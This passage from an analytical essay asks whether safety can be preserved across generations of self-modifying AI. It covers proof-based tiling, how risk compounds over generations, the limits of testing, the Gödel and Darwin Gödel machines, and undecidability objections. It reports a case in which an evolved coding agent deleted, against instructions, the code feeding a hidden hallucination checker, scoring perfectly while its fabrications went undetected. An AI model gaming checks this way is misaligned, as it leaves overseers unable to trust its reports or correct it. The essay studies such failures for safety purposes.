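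Steinhardt's doubt has held up well on the narrow point that the theorem doesn't apply directly to trained networks, because they don't choose their actions by searching for proofs in a fixed system. In a 2015 paper whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report*, Fallenstein and Nate Soares also thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They studied proofs because these were the best available model of how a system could reason about a smarter one.

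Some later work replaces proof with probability. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* drops the assumption that an agent knows exactly which option its future self will consider best. If the agent can be wrong about this by ε, changing its own design can look up to ε better than keeping it. The agent can be sure of keeping its design only if the error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

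### How small risks add up

Fallenstein's other argument doesn't depend on logic. Let p be the chance that a generation approves a bad successor when all the earlier ones were good. If the generations' mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one bad successor in n generations is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

| Chance per generation | 10 generations | 100 generations | 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
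| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

A check that is right 99.9% of the time is therefore quite good for ten generations but inadequate for a thousand. To keep the total risk over 1,000 generations at 1%, the risk per generation can be at most about 0.001%. Fallenstein had billions of rewrites in mind, and suggested in the MIRI interview that a risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough for a 99% chance of success.

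These figures are less alarming if the mistakes are correlated. Suppose that all 1,000 approvals rely on one proof checker, that the checker has a 0.1% chance of containing a fatal bug, and that nothing else can go wrong. The total risk is then 0.1%, because the bug is present for either every generation or none. Steinhardt had suggested using a statistical tool called a martingale because it can bound the total risk over very long periods when failures are correlated. Fallenstein accepted that this allows slightly larger risks at some steps, but thought most steps would still need extremely high confidence.

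The two agreed more on this point than their argument about logic suggests. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post announcing MIRI's main paper on the subject, gives the same reason for interest in proofs: self-modifications should not each add a significant, independent risk of catastrophe. A proof adds no such risk if its axioms are true, but if an axiom is false, every generation that relies on it may fail.

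### What testing can establish

Testing is the obvious alternative to proof. A system that fails in a fraction p of cases passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−pn</sup>. This probability is 5% when pn is about 3. So if we see no failures in n trials, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.001%, we need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

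The risk in the table is the chance that a whole successor is bad, so each trial has to be a whole successor. To bound that chance by testing, a predecessor would have to produce 300,000 successors in the same way and find that all of them were good. Giving 300,000 test questions to one successor only limits how often that successor goes wrong on questions of the same kind. Like the bounds from learning theory, that limit doesn't carry over to different conditions.

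Later generations will face different conditions. As Fallenstein pointed out in the MIRI interview, an early rewrite has to give good results even after the AI has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system, and nobody can simulate that without already having comparable resources. Fallenstein concluded that formal proof was the only known way to be confident enough. That may be true, but such a proof needs a specification and a world model that still hold under those conditions, and both are hard to get even for a household robot.

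### When the standard is also learned

If people wrote the specification and the checker, the thousandth generation must meet the same standard as the first. A learned successor may judge its own successors by a standard it acquired in training. The predecessor then needs a guarantee about that standard as well as about the successor's other behaviour, and the next generation's standard will need another guarantee. Each new standard can also introduce new mistakes, which is how independent risks arise.

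Suppose each heater controller is a network that heats the room whenever the temperature is below a learned threshold, and the first network learned 20 °C. Any threshold up to 22 °C keeps the room below 24 °C. Each network trains the next to imitate it, and the copy's threshold is equally likely to be 0.1 °C higher or lower. Each network checks that its copy's threshold is within 0.1 °C of its own, so every copy passes. But after 1,000 generations the threshold is typically about 3 °C away from where it started, and there is about a 51% chance that at least one generation had a threshold above 22 °C. If every error were upward, the 21st copy's threshold would already be above 22 °C.

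A written cap of 22 °C, like the one for the controller with "warmer" and "cooler" buttons, solves this problem, but no such number exists for honesty or good judgement. A predecessor could require every generation to agree with a fixed set of examples, but the standard could still drift on cases that the examples don't cover. It is much safer to let the learned part look for improvements and leave approval to written code, as Fallenstein proposed, provided someone can write down what the code should approve.

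A graduate student who commented on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* thought MIRI treated self-modification too much as a separate subject, since nearly all learning is a form of it. This is a fair criticism of treating self-modification as exotic, but it also means that a system that keeps learning could drift in the same way without building a separate successor.

### The Gödel machine

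*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. Its initial program has one part that solves problems and another that searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, what is known about the environment, and a utility function that measures success over the rest of the machine's life. It looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now will give higher utility than continuing to search. When the searcher finds both, the machine runs the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

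Because the utility function covers the machine's whole future, a proof that a rewrite is useful also takes account of all the later rewrites it leads to. Schmidhuber considered this one of the design's most important features. Any such proof would satisfy premise 6, so long as the axioms are true and the utility function measures what people want. (Schmidhuber assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but a consistent system can still prove false statements about what a program will do in an unlimited future.)

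But the proofs may be very hard to find. If the new program will also rewrite itself based on proofs in the same system, the machine may need to establish that those proofs are reliable, and Löb's theorem limits its ability to do so. Schmidhuber's example of an easy case is a change that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast. Even there, the machine may have to assume that finding proofs sooner is good.

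Schmidhuber answered Rice's theorem much like the designed-artifact reply does. He argued that the theorem concerns infinite classes of functions, while a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. He accepted that the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove, even with unlimited computing power.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

For AI systems built around language models, that restriction would exclude almost everything. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool that runs tests to a programming agent. The tool might help the agent or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore evaluated changes by experiment instead of requiring proof.

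Their system starts with one programming agent, made of a language model and a little code that gives it one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent studies the records of its own test runs, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The new agent then tries at least ten programming tasks, and up to 200 if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

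After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. The improvements carried over to another model and another test. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer language model, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the first agent's score on Polyglot.

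The archive was important. In the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent, the score twice fell below the parent's before reaching new highs. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder. An archive also makes risk compound less, because people can go back to an earlier agent if a later one turns out badly, provided they notice the fault while they can still stop the later agent.

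This is strong evidence that a series of successors can become more capable without proofs, but much weaker evidence that they would stay safe. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the best agent scored 38.0%, more than seven points above its score on the full test. When a system repeatedly selects the agents that do best on a small test, their scores tend to overstate their ability. The samples are also far too small to detect rare failures. If an agent did nothing harmful in 200 tasks, its rate of harmful behaviour on such tasks could still be 1.5%.

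In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they had never used. The code added markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool, and a hidden checker looked for those markers in the agent's own text, where they would show that it was faking. After two modifications in its lineage, one agent got a perfect score by removing the code that produced the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The inventions continued undetected. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating, so a system that selected only by score would have picked the agent that cheated.

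Zhang and colleagues found this out by reading the code. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties that people want, such as safety, self-improvement could make misalignment worse from one generation to the next. Their own system limited this because the language model's weights never changed and agents could not alter the procedure that maintained the archive and chose parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), some newer systems let agents edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. That is closer to what premise 6 requires than a score for the agent alone, but it still measures performance, not safety.

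### Is it undecidable whether safety will last?

Gumbau Mezquita's more fundamental objection to premise 6 is the theorem that no algorithm decides, for every program, whether the rule Φ that builds its successor preserves its safety. If the theorem were a new obstacle, the designed-artifact reply could fail for the second generation even if it worked for the first.

But Gumbau Mezquita describes the result as Rice's theorem applied to preserving safety instead of to safety itself, and the reply works there too, since a designer can choose the rule Φ as well as the first program. For example, Φ could put every new program inside a filter that replaces unsafe outputs with safe ones. No safe program would then have an unsafe successor, so the theorem, which requires at least one such case, would not apply. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem,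 though it also reduces the capacity for self-improvement.

The theorem also assumes that a successor's behaviour depends only on its predecessor's behaviour. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine edit their own code, so two agents with the same behaviour but different code could produce successors that behave differently. The theorem therefore doesn't cover these agents, though a similar one might.

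Gumbau Mezquita then draws the stronger conclusion that no algorithm can determine whether the next program will be safe, even if we know that the present one is, but this doesn't follow. In the earlier example, a program was safe if it halted with an even number, and Φ turned an output of 2 into 3 and an output of 0 into 4. If such a program takes no input and we know it is safe, we know that it halts, so we can run it and use its output to work out what its successor will do. The theorem relies on programs that may never finish, and those don't count as safe.

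The stronger conclusion is true for some other rules. Take a program that reads a number n and outputs 2 if a second program halts within n steps, and 4 if it doesn't. All its outputs are even, so it is plainly safe. If Φ turns every 2 into 3, the successor is unsafe exactly when the second program eventually halts. But designers don't have to build any predecessor this way.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that having one AI supervise another doesn't help either, because a supervisor weaker than the system it watches will miss part of its behaviour, while an equally powerful one needs its own supervisor, and so on forever. But this assumes that a weaker supervisor sees only the system's outputs on a limited set of inputs. A proof checker can be weaker than the system and still read the whole program and a proof about it. Necula's checker was only a couple of pages long.

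The objection is sound for supervisors that only run tests. If the tests are fixed in advance, someone can construct a series of successors that behave well on the tested inputs and badly on the rest, so that every successor passes and every one is unsafe. Nobody would build such a series by accident, but selection for high scores can also produce a system that passes its test without having the property the test was for, as the agent that removed the markers shows.

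Separate certificates for each generation can together guarantee that safety will last, though Gumbau Mezquita also argues that they never do. The guarantee holds if no version runs until a sound checker has approved it, and if the checker requires, among other things, that each new version keep both the checker and this rule. By induction, every version that runs is then safe, and nobody has to predict what later versions will be like. However, the series may stop early if few trained networks come with a proof.
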